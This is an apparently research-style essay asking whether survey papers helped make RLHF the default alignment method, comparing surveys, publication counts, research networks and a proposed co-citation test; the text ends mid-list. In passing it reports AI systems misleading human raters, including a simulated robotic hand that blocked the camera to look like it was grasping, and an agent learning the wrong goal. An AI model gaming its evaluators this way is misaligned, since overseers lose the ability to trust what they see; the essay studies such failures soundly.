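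| Shen and colleagues, September 2023 | Outputs in line with human values | Outer alignment, inner alignment, interpretability, attacks, evaluation | About 11% (5 of 46 pages) | Debate, task decomposition and others | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2023 | Fitting human preferences or values | Past, present and future of feedback | Nearly all, counting every use of feedback | Scalable oversight, in passing | Yes |
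| Ji and colleagues, 2023, version of February 2024 | Behaving in line with human intentions and values | Forward alignment, backward alignment | About 16% (9 of 57 pages) | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling, assistance games | Yes |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, April 2024 | Meeting human objectives | Reward, feedback, training | Nearly all | None of the six | Yes |
| *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, June 2024 | Matching intended human values | Inductive bias, imitation, feedback from models, feedback from the environment | – | Scalable oversight, as a central challenge | – |
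| Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025 | Reflecting human values, preferences and intention | Reinforcement learning techniques | – | Checkable rewards, for reasoning | Yes |
| *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, August 2025 | – | Steps before, during and after text generation | Little, by design | Steering without training | – |

RLHF takes up anywhere from about a tenth of a survey to nearly all of it. Every survey coded for whether it mentions RLHF's limits does mention them, so readers would seldom have concluded that RLHF was flawless. But they might not have learned that there was anything else to work on, because only two of the nine surveys clearly give sections to any of the six alternatives, and none has a section on agent foundations.

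### Surveys that treat RLHF as the body of alignment

Zhao and colleagues say that alignment should make models act in line with human expectations, and they pick three criteria from earlier work: a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. These criteria are too subjective to write down as a training objective, so developers need people to judge the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues describe RLHF as the well-known way of training on those judgements, and they state that learning from human feedback can fulfil the criteria.

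Each step is reasonable, but together they leave out part of the subject. The survey mentions other criteria, which concern a model's intent, its incentives and its "inner aspects", but sets them aside as "essentially similar" to the first three, or at least open to similar techniques. A model can give helpful, harmless answers throughout training and still have learned a goal its developers did not intend. Other surveys treat this as a separate problem, and better ratings of the model's answers would not obviously solve it.

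Zhao and colleagues group the alternatives under the heading "Alignment without RLHF", which defines them all by the absence of RLHF. They give practical reasons for seeking alternatives: RLHF keeps several models in memory at once, and its usual algorithm is complex and sensitive to its settings. The alternatives include DPO and methods that use an existing reward model to select good answers for fine-tuning. Another method departs further from RLHF by having simulated agents rate and criticise each other's answers.

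Zhao and colleagues are also optimistic about human judgement. Following the developers of Llama 2, they argue that raters can judge answers that are better than any they could write themselves, which lets RLHF go beyond imitation. Casper and colleagues point to the limits of this judgement, citing an experiment in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Both points can be true, since they concern different tasks, but the alignment section of Zhao's survey includes only the first.

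Zhao's survey, a preprint that is still being revised, has only partly kept up with changes in practice since 2022. The alignment section in version 18, dated March 2026, is still built around a three-step explanation of RLHF with InstructGPT as the main example, and most of its other examples are models from 2022 and 2023. It also covers DPO, some of DPO's later variants, and training that scores each step of a model's reasoning. The emphasis on RLHF isn't exactly wrong, since RLHF still dominates the stage that fits models to people's preferences, but it gives a newcomer in 2026 the impression that alignment consists only of that stage.

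Other authors have referred their readers to surveys like this one. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), itself a survey, would give a reader who relied on it a narrow and imprecise account of alignment. Its section on alignment methods mostly describes other surveys. It recommends "Zhao et al. (2023)", presumably the same work, as "a comprehensive survey of alignment", although that survey covers language models generally and has only one section on alignment. It also gives "societal impacts" as its example of outer alignment, a term that normally refers to choosing the right training objective.

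The reference list of *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) begins with three surveys of alignment. One, from 2026, reviews progress in alignment "from the perspective of reward design". The list also includes the InstructGPT paper, so the surveys don't replace the original work here.

### Surveys with a wider scheme

Shen and colleagues noticed the narrowing as early as September 2023. They named five earlier reviews, including Zhao's, and wrote that these focused mainly on outer alignment and often overlooked other topics. Outer alignment means giving a model the right objective to train on, and RLHF is a method for that. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained model pursues this objective. Shen and colleagues had a reason to stress the gap, since it justified writing another survey, but their description fits the table.

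Their own survey has about five pages on RLHF and similar supervised methods, about five on scalable oversight, and eleven on evaluation. It classifies RLHF as "non-recursive oversight", separate from methods that use AI to help people supervise AI. This label defines RLHF by its lack of recursion, while Zhao's survey labels the alternatives by their lack of RLHF. A newcomer will learn the same algorithm from both surveys but form opposite impressions of which methods are normal and which need an explanation.

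Shen and colleagues also call AI alignment "pre-paradigmatic", and point out that researchers disagree on basic terms, including the definition of alignment. They were describing the whole field, going back to Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960 about machines whose purposes differ from ours. The part of the field that trained commercial chatbots was much more settled, so RLHF could still have been the accepted paradigm there by 2023.

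Ji and colleagues group their four areas of alignment into two halves that form a cycle. Forward alignment is training meant to make a system aligned. Backward alignment is checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. What people learn from backward alignment should guide the next round of training. Within forward alignment, the survey has 16 pages on learning from feedback, including RLHF, and seven on dealing with situations unlike the training data. Within backward alignment, it has 13 pages on testing and interpreting systems and five on governance.

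The survey by Ji and colleagues presents human feedback as a cause of misalignment before presenting it as a remedy. An early section says that raters bring cultural biases, that some may deliberately mislead developers, and that a single reward model may fail to represent a diverse society. The survey also describes a failure that better feedback wouldn't prevent, and that has no obvious place in Zhao's alignment section. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. When they moved the coin for testing, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal. According to Ji and colleagues, this can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified.

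These schemes can classify the same method differently. Shen and colleagues treat Constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles, as a form of scalable oversight. Zhao and colleagues mention AI feedback as a variation on the second step of RLHF, then discuss Constitutional AI again under "Alignment without RLHF". Someone counting how often surveys cover alternatives to RLHF could include or exclude Constitutional AI with equal justification, and the choice would change the totals a good deal.

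Both broad surveys of alignment appeared within a year of ChatGPT, so a newcomer in late 2023 could find a long, free account of the field in which RLHF took up less than a fifth of the space. This is evidence against the idea that reviews simply hid the rest of the field. Their influence also depended on which ones people read. General surveys of language models probably reached more people than surveys of alignment, because far more people wanted to learn about language models. Comparing citation counts for all nine surveys on a single date would be a first step in checking this.

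The later surveys in the sample cover narrower topics. A narrow survey can draw attention to alternatives, as *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* does by describing several routes that rely less on human judgement. It calls scalable oversight a critical challenge and says that researchers know too little about how reliable a model's feedback on itself is.

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* covers methods even further removed from RLHF, which change the prompt, adjust token probabilities during generation, or correct the answer afterwards. However, it acknowledges that these methods need a capable base model, which may have to be fine-tuned first. Its experiments used only the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. In practice, some of the alternatives that surveys describe are additions to a model already trained with RLHF,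 so evidence that they work does not show that they could replace it.

### What a stated selection rule turned up

Kirk and colleagues explain how they chose the papers for their survey. They searched a database of language research and the relevant section of arXiv for titles containing at least two words from a list that included "human", "feedback", "value" and "reinforcement". After removing duplicates they had 175 papers, of which 57 met their criteria, and they found another 38 through the references in those papers. To test the criteria, two people judged the same 70 papers and agreed on 82% of them. The automated search stopped in February 2023, before the first surveys of alignment methods for language models appeared.

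Of the 95 papers, 72 were used to describe how people train models on feedback. Twenty-two of these came from 2014 to 2019 and used older kinds of language model. They aimed for better translations or more engaging dialogue, and their authors wrote about preferences. None aimed at alignment with human values. Many of the later papers used similar techniques but said their purpose was to make models more ethical, more "pro-social" or better aligned with values. This suggests that the language of alignment reached language-model research between about 2019 and early 2023, too early for surveys of language-model alignment to have introduced it. The sample leaves out theoretical work and experiments with games, where people were already discussing alignment.

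The survey also shows how many options were available before the first surveys. It describes six ways to use feedback:

- reinforcement learning from direct human judgements
- reinforcement learning from indirect signals, such as the tone of a conversation
- a second model that steers the first away from bad text
- feedback during pretraining
- fine-tuning on preferred examples
- prompting

The first of the six methods takes up about two-fifths of the discussion, so it was already the leading one, but researchers had working versions of them all. Some had also found that generating several answers and choosing the best with the preference model could match or beat reinforcement learning.

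### Does criticism keep RLHF at the centre?

Three of the nine surveys are mainly critical, and two of those are specifically about RLHF. Their criticism may not have weakened RLHF's position, because a long study of a method's faults is also a sign to readers that the method is important.

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into two groups. A problem is "tractable" if better methods could address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Their list begins with problems in collecting feedback. Six of the first nine are tractable, including unrepresentative raters and careless mistakes. The three fundamental ones are that people can't judge very difficult tasks well, that a model can mislead them into approving bad answers, and that good feedback will always cost more than poor feedback.

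Casper and colleagues illustrate how RLHF can go wrong with a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and they approved when the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, presumably because a second camera angle would help. The example also illustrates the fundamental version of the problem, in which a model does something that no available view could reveal.

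A critique of this kind arguably strengthens the method it attacks. Its chapters follow the steps of RLHF, so readers must learn the method to understand the objections. Each tractable problem gives researchers a defined project with a clear measure of success, and solving it improves RLHF. Kuhn thought that one function of a paradigm was to supply such puzzles.

Chaudhari and colleagues complain about refinements to RLHF and urge readers to question each assumption of the original design. But they name only two main ways of making a model serve its users' objectives, imitating good examples and RLHF, and observe that people commonly call the process "fine-tuning" or "alignment". Their section on moving beyond reinforcement learning takes up about two pages near the end. They also offer the survey as a reference for people who want to build on existing RLHF work, who will probably produce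 more such refinements.

The opposing argument is that companies had already deployed RLHF to millions of people. Casper and colleagues observe that research and product teams knew about many of its shortcomings, but that few had set them out publicly. If critics had ignored RLHF to avoid promoting it, companies would have kept using it and the public would have known less about its faults. The problems that the survey classifies as fundamental are also, in effect, reasons to work on other approaches. Casper and colleagues state that RLHF is not a complete framework for developing safe AI, recommend several independent safeguards, and distinguish RLHF as an engineering tool from RLHF as a strategy for alignment.

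Most of Kirk and colleagues' objections concern the people who give feedback and would apply equally to DPO. In one of Anthropic's projects, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and in OpenAI's WebGPT project the top five supplied half. Only nine of the 50 papers on modern language models properly documented who their raters were. These findings give researchers reasons to ask whose preferences the model is learning rather than to improve the algorithm, and Kirk and colleagues suggest looking to law and democratic theory for answers.

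Someone could measure the effect on later research by sorting the papers that cite *Open Problems* according to whether they repair a part of RLHF, develop something different, or only mention the critique in an introduction. Papers that cite the broader surveys would provide a comparison. Judging only from the texts, the critiques probably made RLHF both better known and less trusted. RLHF could still remain the default, because a company can distrust its method and have nothing better to use. But a loss of trust doesn't fit well with the idea that reviewers persuaded the field to accept RLHF uncritically.

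### Surveys written by machines

Since 2023, a growing share of surveys has been written partly or wholly by language models. Lin and colleagues found 10,063 computer-science papers from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "review". The number published rose every year, and faster from about 2022.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used a classifier that reads titles and abstracts to estimate that about 12,000 reviews and position papers in computer science were posted on arXiv in 2025. A commercial detector flagged 43% of their sample of these as machine-generated, up from 7% in 2023. For other papers, the figure rose from 3% to 23%. A second method, based on adjective use, gave a smaller gap for 2025, with 28% for reviews and 19% for other papers.

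The detectors can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one whose author used a model to improve the English, so these figures don't mean that machines wrote two-fifths of the reviews. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the commercial detector on the full text of 65 reviews with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 33. They also point out that flagged ordinary papers outnumber flagged reviews almost six to one, because there are far more ordinary papers, and they question whether arXiv's restriction on reviews makes sense.

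Among the topics with at least 100 papers in their data, "Safety Research" had the highest proportion of reviews and position papers, at about 60%, compared with about 4% for control engineering. The topic labels come from an online library and are sometimes wrong, and this one may include kinds of safety unrelated to AI. If the figure is even roughly right for AI safety, a newcomer searching arXiv is unusually likely to find a summary or opinion before any experiment. Reviews would then have more chance to shape how people see this field than they do in most other fields of computer science.

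*Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes literature surveys, including on alignment. The system searches a database of 680,000 papers, summarises each relevant one on a "card", and revises an outline as it reads. It consults at least 1,000 papers before a language model drafts the text. The paper includes extracts on alignment from this system and an older one. In one extract, the chapter on techniques begins with RLHF, "a pivotal approach in aligning Large Language Models (LLMs) with human values and preferences". The extract describes models as learning through direct interaction with human evaluators, but omits the reward model that makes RLHF practical.

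The extracts repeat the standard account, moving from values to preferences and calling RLHF essential, but they add a mistake. Some of this may come from the survey's sources, since at least six of the first 21 entries in its reference list are surveys or reviews. The list includes papers on marketing and supply chains, which have little to do with alignment. But the extracts also discuss accountability, cultural differences, and inner and outer alignment, so the machine evidently drew on parts of the wider schemes too. These are demonstrations from a technical paper, and there are too few of them to show what machine-written surveys usually contain.

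The quality of machine-written surveys is hard to judge because language models do most of the evaluation. Three language models gave the new system an average score of 4.75 out of 5. Language models also judged its surveys better than human-written ones in 60% of direct comparisons, which covered ten topics but not alignment. The study's seven human experts compared machine-written surveys only with each other. About 30% of the system's statements lacked full support from the sources it cited, and a newcomer can't easily tell which ones.

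Lin and colleagues report that many surveys suspected of being machine-written copy their categories from earlier surveys or from Wikipedia. They fear that such surveys will start citing one another and raise the standing of whatever they include. If so, the headings that human authors chose in 2023 could stay in use long after the reasons for choosing them have gone. But they also say that machine-written surveys often miss influential papers and cite obscure ones. Such a survey might repeat the standard account of RLHF without citing the papers behind it, so its influence would not appear in those papers' citation counts.

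Machine-written surveys came too late to help make RLHF the default. The detector flagged only a small share of reviews in 2023, and by then the leading laboratories had been using RLHF for at least a year. Such surveys could still help keep an old description in circulation, because a system that summarizes the majority view in a thousand papers will be slow to reflect changes in the field.

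## What publication counts and research networks show

Survey papers show how reviewers describe alignment, but not how much work researchers do on each part of it. The usual way to estimate that is to count papers. This count is a publication proxy for attention, which nobody can measure directly, and it misses work that never becomes a paper.

Recent counts show that research on RLHF has grown very fast, though work on training models to be aligned still isn't the largest topic in AI safety. These counts can't show whether review articles contributed to the growth. That would take evidence about which papers researchers cite together, which recent network studies of the field don't measure.

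### RLHF papers on arXiv

A search of arXiv titles and abstracts for RLHF, reward models, DPO and preference optimisation finds 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. A separate search for many phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once, finds 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025.

| Year | RLHF and related terms | Change on previous year | AI safety phrases | Change on previous year |
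|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | – | 351 | – |
| 2022 | 43 | × 1.7 | 427 | × 1.2 |
| 2023 | 275 | × 6.4 | 890 | × 2.1 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | × 3.7 | 2,191 | × 2.5 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | × 1.8 | 3,813 | × 1.7 |

Over the four years, the RLHF count grew about 71-fold and the safety count about 11-fold, multiplying by an average of 2.9 and 1.8 a year, respectively. Most of the difference arose in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the two counts grew at almost the same rate, by 76% and 74%.

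The steepest rise in RLHF papers came in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release and in the same year as DPO and the first surveys of language-model alignment. Annual totals can't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

RLHF's share of safety research can't be calculated from these two totals, because some RLHF papers are not about safety. An engineer who uses DPO to make a model's summaries shorter may never mention safety, and that paper would raise only the RLHF count. Dividing the 1,777 RLHF papers from 2025 by the 3,813 safety papers gives 47%, up from 7% in 2021, but neither figure is a share of safety research. If a year had 100 safety papers and 60 RLHF papers, and 15 papers were both, the same division would give 60%, while the real share would be 15%. Calculating the real share requires a count of the papers that match both searches, which nobody appears to have published.

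The search may also overstate growth, because it matches terms that earlier papers on the same ideas didn't always use. Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as learning from human preferences, and the term DPO didn't exist until 2023, so papers from 2021 had fewer terms to match. If the search missed half of the relevant papers from 2021 and none from 2025, the true growth was about 36-fold. The bias is worse for agent foundations, because a search for that phrase finds very little before 2024, although such research goes back more than a decade.

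Other safety topics also grew during RLHF's rise. The number of arXiv papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its output, increased nearly tenfold, from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That was not far below the growth rate for safety research generally.

### How much of the growth comes from language models

RLHF's growth looks less exceptional beside that of other AI topics. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They extracted keywords from each paper with software and counted how often each topic appeared.

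Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about an 11-fold increase in three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, increased 16-fold over the same period, from about 128 to 2,101. The total number of accepted papers only a little more than doubled. Khanbayov and Kurban call these sudden rises "phase transitions" and contrast them with reinforcement learning, which grew steadily from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

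These figures suggest that the growth of language-model research explains a large part of RLHF's growth but leaves a substantial part unexplained. If the share of language-model papers concerning RLHF had been the same in 2025 as in 2022, the arXiv count would have risen about 11-fold, from 43 to about 470. The actual count was nearly four times that. The estimate is rough because it mixes preprints with conference papers. ChatGPT's success, the arrival of DPO, public sets of comparisons and reviews could all have contributed to the rest of the increase.

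Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that reinforcement learning grew faster in 2024 and 2025, and they hypothesize that RLHF and related methods brought new people to the subject. However, they did not count RLHF papers separately.

Their data also show how much a count depends on the keywords chosen. In 2025, 1,296 papers had the exact keyword "large language models", about a third of the number with any keyword containing "language model". Both figures are correct, and someone comparing RLHF with the growth of language models could use either.

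It is also hard to say how a topic would have grown in other circumstances. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a rule for spotting topics that were about to take off, based on how new they were, how fast they were growing, how many conferences they had reached and how many papers they had. Applied to data from 2022, the rule picked out 71 topics, of which 19 at least tripled their annual paper count by 2025. It missed 11 others that did the same. That is twice as good as picking at random, but most of the picks were still wrong. Extending the trend from before 2023 is therefore not enough to show that surveys made RLHF grow faster than it otherwise would have.

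### What safety papers at conferences are about

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, classified the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, using their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety and assigned each of these to one of 17 topics. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, before that year's NeurIPS).

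A second classification covers more conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Silva mainly studies racial harm, which safety papers hardly ever mention, but also sorts 2,182 safety papers by topic.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
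| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| All other topics | 240 (10.3%) | 200 (9.2%) |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

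(The 657 interpretability papers in the table match the arXiv figure for 2025 only by coincidence.)

Interpretability is the largest topic in both datasets. Alignment training, the category closest to RLHF, comes second in one and third in the other, just behind red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Four out of five safety papers in each dataset are mainly about topics other than alignment training, which suggests that RLHF did not simply take over safety research.

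Still, counts of "alignment training" papers may overstate the amount of work on RLHF, because the category can include other ways of training a model to behave well. They may also understate it, because both classifications leave out papers that aren't mainly about safety. Silva puts work on performance or efficiency in a separate class for general machine learning, which would probably include a paper on making DPO run faster. RLHF could therefore be the standard method in industry, and the subject of well over a thousand preprints a year, while most safety researchers study other things.

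A narrower comparison gives more support to the claim that RLHF became dominant. Researchers use interpretability and red-teaming to examine a model, not to give it its goals, so these aren't really rivals to RLHF. Alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations are closer to being alternatives. Among papers on these three topics, alignment training accounts for 71% at the three conferences and 73% at the ten. The boundaries are imperfect, because scalable oversight methods often supply feedback for RLHF, but most papers on how to make a model do what people want are about training.

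The agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because both classifications used DeepSeek models that read only titles and abstracts, and both first sorted papers into the same four broad classes. Silva checked a sample with Gemma, a model from another family, which put 85% of the papers in the same broad topic group. Where the two models disagreed on other labels, such as whether a paper belonged in the study at all, one of the study's authors sided with the original labels 73% of the time.

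### Six papers in 2020

Silva reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But conferences accepted slightly more papers on agent foundations in 2025 (about eight) than in 2020 (six). The share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

How far agent foundations fell behind depends on the comparison. The ten conferences accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so agent foundations would have needed about 17 papers to keep up, nine more than it had. To keep its share of safety research, it would have needed 226, over 200 more than it had. The larger gap mostly reflects the arrival of people working on language models, few of whom would have studied idealised agents anyway.

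With a base of 34 papers, one more or less changes the share by about three percentage points. Silva marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable for this reason.

The small numbers also help explain why the two classifications disagree about the early years. At the three conferences, the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a road sign with stickers that make a vision system misread it. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work made up 19 of the 34 safety papers in 2020. Silva counts adversarial robustness as safety research when it concerns language models or agents, but as ordinary reliability research when it concerns a narrow vision system. Interpretability counts as safety research even when it studies a toy model, if the work gives general insight.

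The choice of conferences matters too, since seven of Silva's ten are missing from the other dataset. The other three accepted only 26, 31 and 48 safety papers in 2020, 2021 and 2022. With so few papers, reclassifying ten of them could change which topic comes first. These explanations are plausible, but nobody appears to have compared the two datasets paper by paper.

Silva compared the new dataset with an earlier one. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broad definition of safety that included robustness and uncertainty. Of the papers they classified as safety, 1,882 were also in Silva's dataset. Silva classified only 27% of these as safety, with 31% as reliability research, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. An approach's percentage share of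 "safety research" therefore means little unless the term is defined.

Conference papers also show only part of the field. Safety researchers publish a lot in preprints, workshops, company reports and online forums, and theorists may have less reason than others to submit to a machine-learning conference. A low number of agent foundations papers at ICML is some evidence about what machine-learning researchers work on, but much weaker evidence about how many people study idealised agents.

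### Who writes with whom

A network shows how papers or people are connected, which publication counts don't. Roytburg and Miller built the largest recent network of the field to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions.

They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They then kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. An author counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all the matching terms in their papers came from one list.

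Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, either safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The communities are evidently separate to some degree, but just over half of the authors in the network had used terms from both the safety and ethics lists, so many don't belong clearly to either side.

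Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection between the communities depends heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Shuffling the labels only lowers the figure to 53%, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone.

The study can't show whether RLHF displaced its rivals, because it doesn't group researchers by alignment method. A researcher who worked only on RLHF and one who worked only on debate would probably both count as safety authors, so the network would not show any gap between them.

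Co-authorship is also the wrong kind of link for studying reviews. Roytburg and Miller chose it because writing a paper with someone shows real engagement with their work, whereas people cite papers for many reasons, some trivial. They acknowledge that this leaves out influence through reading, which is how reviews have almost all of their influence. A newcomer who learned about alignment from a survey and never met its authors would have no link to them in a co-authorship network.

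### Which topics appear together

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the same division through the content of papers. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an existing collection and from 35 prominent laboratories and researchers. They explored the data with a network that links words appearing in the same title or abstract, then developed categories by hand. One of the two researchers labeled each paper with up to three risks it addressed and up to three remedies it proposed.

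The label for fine-tuning with RLHF or AI feedback appears 78 times, and the label for scalable oversight appears 29 times. Decision theory appears 74 times, and formal work on corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to accept correction, appears 32 times. Theory therefore looks much more prominent here than at the conferences, presumably because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched where safety researchers publish. One paper can have several labels, so these counts can't be converted into shares of the field.

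The categories also don't separate RLHF from its alternatives. The largest category concerned with rewards, with 122 labels, combines reward modelling, which is part of RLHF, with inverse reinforcement learning, one of the approaches RLHF is supposed to have displaced.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how far each safety or ethics paper engaged with the other field. About 95% hardly did so. Among the rest were 59 papers that brought safety and ethics together and 32 that attacked the other field's position. Work on learning rewards and preferences features in 25% of the first group (15 papers) and 38% of the second (12 papers), compared with 10% of the papers that ignored the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields meet most directly over value alignment, where researchers on one side have methods for teaching a model values and those on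 the other ask whose values they are.

Both safety and ethics researchers have reasons to cite papers on learning from preferences. These papers may therefore be like the ones that gained most from reviews in McMahan and McFarland's study, which connected different groups. But the evidence comes from the subjects of 27 papers. It doesn't show which older works those papers cite, and learning from preferences is a much broader category than RLHF.

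### A citation test that nobody has run

No one appears to have published a citation study that compares RLHF with its alternatives before and after the surveys came out. Such a study could use open databases such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which record the references of many papers, including preprints, and arXiv, which keeps the older versions of each survey.

A study would first choose surveys by a stated rule and record when each appeared and what it cited. It would then take papers published before each survey, sort them by approach, and count how often later papers cited each pair together. It would have to leave the surveys themselves out of the count, since a survey that cites 300 papers creates almost 45,000 pairs on its own.

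The counts need an adjustment for growth, because co-citations rise when there are simply more papers. One common adjustment is:

strength of link = c₁₂ / √(c₁ × c₂)

Here c₁₂ is the number of later papers that cite both works, and c₁ and c₂ are the numbers that cite each one. If 100 papers cite one work, 400 cite another and 50 cite both, the strength is 50/√40,000, or 0.25. If all three numbers quadruple because the field has grown, the strength remains 0.25. It changes only if researchers cite the two works together more or less often relative to how often they cite each one.

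#### A toy network

An invented example shows how the test would work. R and S are papers about RLHF, D is about debate between AI systems, and G is about assistance games. A survey discusses R, S and D but leaves out G. In the six months before the survey, 20 new papers cite R, and in the six months after it, 60 do. The table gives separate counts of those papers that also cite S, D or G, under three assumptions about what happened.

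| Also cited with R | Before the survey | After, if only the field grew | After, if a product drew people to RLHF | After, if the survey guided readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (RLHF, in the survey) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| D (debate, in the survey) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| G (assistance games, left out) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

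The link between the two RLHF papers gets stronger in both of the last two columns, so it can't distinguish a successful product from an influential survey. Comparing D and G is more useful, because they were equally well placed before the survey. If a product draws people to RLHF, D and G lose ground equally, since there is no obvious reason it would help one more than the other. If the survey guides its readers, D's co-citations with R grow 4.5-fold while G's grow 1.5-fold, a threefold difference.

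In the last two columns, G's co-citations rise from four to six while its share halves. Someone looking only at the count would see G cited more often than ever and might not notice that the field was shifting to other work.

#### Matching and product releases

A real study would replace D and G with many matched pairs, each made up of a paper that a survey cited and one that it left out. The two papers would be similar in age and subject, with similar citation counts before the survey appeared. The omitted paper should also be one that the survey could easily have included, which researchers could check with McMahan and McFarland's measure of reviewability.

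Matching can't remove every difference between the papers. A reviewer may have included debate because people in the field could already see that it was about to become popular. One check is to pretend the survey appeared six months earlier. If the cited papers were already getting more attention than their matches by then, the reviewer was probably following the field.

Preprint surveys allow a better check, because their authors keep revising them. If an early version of Zhao and colleagues' survey cited one paper and a version a year later added a similar one, the second paper could serve as a comparison for the first during that year. The reviewers eventually thought both papers worth citing, so the papers would differ mostly in when the survey first cited them.

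The effects of product releases on citations can be hard to separate from those of surveys. ChatGPT came out about six months before the first survey of feedback methods for language models, so monthly data might show two separate changes, but papers take several months to write, and ChatGPT could still have been affecting citations when the surveys appeared. Comparing cited and omitted papers within the same month deals with much of this problem, since both papers in a pair went through the same events. However, a product release can also favour one paper in particular. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT pointed readers to InstructGPT, and Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 may have drawn attention to the papers behind its training method. The study would have to drop such papers or analyse them separately.

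Dropping papers that can't be matched with a similar paper the surveys don't cite would exclude the InstructGPT paper, which is probably the most important one for the claim. Almost every survey of alignment cites it, so it has no such match. The test could show whether surveys affected less famous papers and the alternatives to RLHF, but not whether they made InstructGPT famous.

The comparison could also underestimate the influence of surveys. If reading a survey made people curious about alignment in general, they might find the omitted papers too, which would shrink the gap within each pair. Researchers could check for this by comparing entire approaches as well as individual papers. They could also run the same analysis on a topic largely unrelated to alignment that grew just as suddenly, such as diffusion models. If a similar gap appeared between cited and omitted papers there, the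 pattern would be a general effect of surveys in fast-growing fields, not specific to RLHF.

#### Newcomers

Surveys should matter most to newcomers to a subject, and the test could check this by separating first-time authors on alignment from experienced ones. Most safety papers now seem to come from people outside the original community, who are less likely to have learned about debate or assistance games from colleagues who worked on them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a connection to an established safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts did. The search for these connections probably missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, far too few to explain the change.

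If surveys shaped the field, newcomers should have shifted their citations towards the papers covered in those surveys more than experienced researchers did. If both groups shifted equally and at the same time, a product release or a new result would be a better explanation. Researchers could also compare newcomers who cited a survey with those who did not, but people often read surveys without citing them, and those who cite one may already have been more interested in RLHF.

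#### The number of papers available

The test would be weakest for the period that matters most to the claim. The arXiv search finds only 68 papers on RLHF and related terms from 2021 and 2022. Even if the true number is twice that, there would be few matched pairs from before the first surveys, and one popular paper could determine the result. The search finds 1,285 papers from 2023 and 2024, so a study of surveys published in 2025 would have far more data. But RLHF was already the standard method by then, so the results would show whether surveys help keep it prominent without showing whether they made it prominent in the first place.

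## Which other approaches to oversight were left aside

Paper counts can show that an approach to alignment got little attention, but not what became of it. Saying that RLHF "sidelined" the alternatives runs together four outcomes:

- Few people ever studied the approach.
- Researchers studied it, but no company has said that it uses the approach in its products.
- Developers built parts of it into RLHF.
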